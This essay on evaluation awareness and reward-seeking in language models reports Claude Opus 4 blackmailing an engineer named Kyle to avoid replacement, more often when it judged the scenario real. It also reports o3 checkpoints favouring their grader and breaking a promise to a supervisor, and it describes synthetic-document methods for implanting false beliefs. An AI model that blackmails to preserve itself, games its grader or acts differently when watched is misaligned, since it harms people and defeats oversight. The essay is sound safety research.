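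Across 500 runs, Opus 4 wrote that the situation was real 21.4% of the time, and it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of those runs. It wrote that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time, and it blackmailed him in 6.5% of those runs. It gave no verdict in the remaining runs.

The same reasoning produced both Opus 4's verdict on whether the situation was real and its decision on whether to commit blackmail, so the two could share a cause. Blackmail was about eight times as common after a "real" verdict as after a "test" verdict, but this doesn't show that believing the situation is real makes blackmail eight times as likely. Suppose the verdict has no effect. In 100 of 500 runs, the model reasons hastily, calls the situation real 80% of the time and commits blackmail 60% of the time. In the other 400, it reasons carefully, calls the situation real 10% of the time and commits blackmail 5% of the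 time. Blackmail will then follow 42% of the "real" verdicts and 8% of the "test" verdicts.

A model that already leaned towards blackmail might also talk itself into taking the threat seriously. Its verdict might not be what it believes, either. Anthropic says it can't be sure of any conclusion about the model's "true beliefs", because stated reasoning can be unfaithful.

The notice itself had a large effect. With the notice, Opus 4's overall blackmail rate would have been only about 30% even if it had blackmailed Kyle in every run without a verdict. Without the notice, the rate was 86% when the model faced replacement, and 96% when the company had also turned against the model's assigned goal. The researchers decided which runs included the notice, so this difference is good evidence that the notice reduced blackmail. It may have done so by making the model suspect a test, or just by making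 it stop and think.

### Suspicions the model doesn't state

Sorting also fails when a model recognises a test without saying so. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues relay evidence from two Anthropic system cards in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes that the model was aware of a grader, the automated process that scores its work. These included episodes where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. For Claude Fable 5, steering the activations against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its scores.

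*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal representation of being tested does not reliably predict whether the model will mention the test, or how strongly the representation will affect its output. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers inserted or removed reasoning about being tested, which changed how often models acted covertly. In another experiment, steering models' awareness of tests changed their behaviour in directions that varied by model. So suspecting a test can affect what a model does, but the gap between 55.1% and 6.5% doesn't measure how much that suspicion affected Opus 4.

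### Teaching two copies opposite things

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether models do what they think a grader rewards even when their users or developers want something else. They call this reward-seeking. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so it could encourage reward-seeking. This is hard to see from outside because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants. A shorter post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, also describes the work.

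The researchers couldn't rely on stating the grader's preferences in a prompt, because a model might disbelieve the prompt or suspect a trap. So they used synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages that treat a claim as true. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on that information, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

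Teaching a model a single belief turned out to give ambiguous results. Python programmers can build a list with a loop or with a shorter expression called a comprehension. If a model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts writing them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must support EU law and started writing comprehensions.

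The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

grader gap = *R*(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − *R*(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions),

where *R* is the share of programs that use comprehensions. If the shares are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap.

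This comparison supports a causal conclusion because the researchers chose what each copy learned. That rules out a possibility in Anthropic's experiment, that a hasty or careful train of thought determined the belief. The two copies also start out identical and train on similar amounts of similar text, so shared side effects should largely cancel out.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this error to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. The method did find that the leadership-pleasing model put the leadership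 first, so it doesn't always pick the grader.

### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then studied four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers taught copies of each version about the preferences of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. They used 36 copies per version to test every pair of these on three points of coding style, in both directions.

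On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, whichever other party it was set against. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

The researchers also tested honesty with a task in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but can't finish the job without it. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

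| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one run, picked as an illustration, a late copy recalled that the leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that its work is usually graded on whether the tests pass, made the promise, and used the tool anyway. The model was right about what its developers wanted. An audit like this shows how much weight a model gives to its grader without relying on any reported probability.

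The rise might also have occurred because later versions absorb the documents better, or because they reason for longer and so remember them more often. The researchers examined several such explanations and found none that accounted for the results. The small changes in the other gaps are also evidence against better absorption, but only weak evidence, because a model that didn't care whether it satisfied users or EU law would show little gap between them however well it had absorbed the documents.

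### Does the model really believe what it was taught?

The two-copy comparison shows that the documents changed the models' choices. To credit a belief with the change, we also need evidence that a trained-in claim works like an ordinary belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by giving Llama 3.3 70B 24 false claims, from plausible recent news to a law that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. They compared three methods:

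- a system prompt arguing for the claim, the best of 20 that another model had written
- mechanistic editing, which alters the parts of the model associated with a particular fact
- synthetic documents, 40,000 for each claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

They then tested how deeply the model held each claim. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven and account for the higher temperature when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. It should also keep the belief when told that its training included something false, or when another model argues against it for four turns.

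Prompting and training on documents both got models to use the implanted claims in related tasks, while editing mostly failed. When challenged, prompted models often gave up the claims, while models trained on documents usually kept them, except for some claims that contradicted basic knowledge. For example, the model taught the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could call it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Asking Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, to think for longer made little difference to its implanted beliefs.

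Slocum and colleagues also used ordinary truth probes, which mostly classified the claims as true whether they came from prompts or documents, and so missed a difference that arguing with the model had exposed. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller Llama model to pick out implanted falsehoods, detected most of those that came from documents but missed the most plausible ones, which were about recent events. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the probe may have been responding to the style of the documents, which used more words of surprise than ordinary web text.

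Later work raised doubts about why the method succeeds. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that told a false story, such as Ed Sheeran winning the Olympic 100 metres, while repeatedly warning that it was false. The models' average rate of belief in the stories rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, although they recognised the stories as false when they read the same documents in a prompt. One commenter in a forum discussion of the paper argued that implanting beliefs therefore works for surprising reasons and is less likely to keep working. That seems fair, because a model that learned to heed such warnings in training might also learn to discount invented documents. The result doesn't show, however, that the implanted beliefs are shallow.

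A model may fail to recall even a deeply held belief when it is relevant. Højmark and colleagues changed the recipe to make their claims more prominent, partly by leaving out the web pages, but the models still seldom recalled the claims in some tasks. A gap of zero could therefore mean either that a model ignores its grader's preferences or that it didn't recall them.

### What a retrained copy says about the original

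An auditor who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use this method. The o3 study required OpenAI's cooperation, and its coding-style tests alone required 144 retrained copies.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to replace those copies with one model that believes any claim placed inside a special tag. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of claims, where each document had its claim in the tag. With 10,000 claims, the model answered simple questions as if a new claim were true, without citing the prompt, 86% of the time, up from 9%. It abandoned a claim when challenged more often than models trained on a single claim did.

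In the blackmail scenario, Sutradhar and Roger tried to set the belief that Anthropic had only used for sorting. They used a larger model, trained in the same way and then rewarded for not mentioning the tag. When they stated in the tag that the mailbox was real, the model blackmailed Kyle in 8 of 120 runs, compared with 13 of 120 without the statement, which is not a clear difference. But the model called the scenario a test in only 5 of 120 runs even without the statement, so there was little suspicion to remove. They also don't claim that the model believed the statement.

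The training itself made a much bigger difference. The original model committed blackmail in 121 of 240 runs, and the trained one in 33. An auditor who used the trained model's rate to estimate the original's would greatly underestimate it.

Training on a single claim can also have wide effects. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original model put the probability at 0.8% on average, but models trained on one false claim put it at 34%. Audit scenarios often feature invented companies, so this training might make a test more convincing to the model regardless of what the training documents were about. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* found that such training also blurred the internal distinction between true and false statements in small Llama models, while training on neutral conversations did not.

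Comparing two copies removes only the side effects they share. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents reduced the rate of broken promises well below the original's, probably because both drew attention to honesty. The gap between the copies may still be informative, but neither copy's rate is a good estimate of the original's. Reading thousands of documents about graders could also make both copies think about graders more than the original does, which would widen the gap. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't broadly compare the retrained models with the originals on unrelated prompts.

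### Setting a probability

These studies taught models plain claims, but an auditor of medical decisions needs to set a probability. The auditor could teach one copy of the model that 5% of patients with a certain record have the illness, and another copy that 20% do. If the first copy didn't test such patients and the second did, the auditor could infer, without asking for a credence, that the model's decision threshold lies between those figures and its cost ratio between 4 and 19.

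This would work only if each copy acted on the figure it had learned and the training didn't change its values, and the auditor can't safely assume either. The tests of depth measure whether a model accepts a claim, not whether it acts on a credence of exactly 20%. And when Yamin and colleagues put the true probability in the prompt, the values they inferred from the models' decisions also changed. The auditor could at least ask both copies for their probabilities. If the reports moved from 5% to 20% but the decisions stayed the same at every level of risk, either the training changed the reports without changing the belief the model acts on, or the decisions don't depend on that belief.
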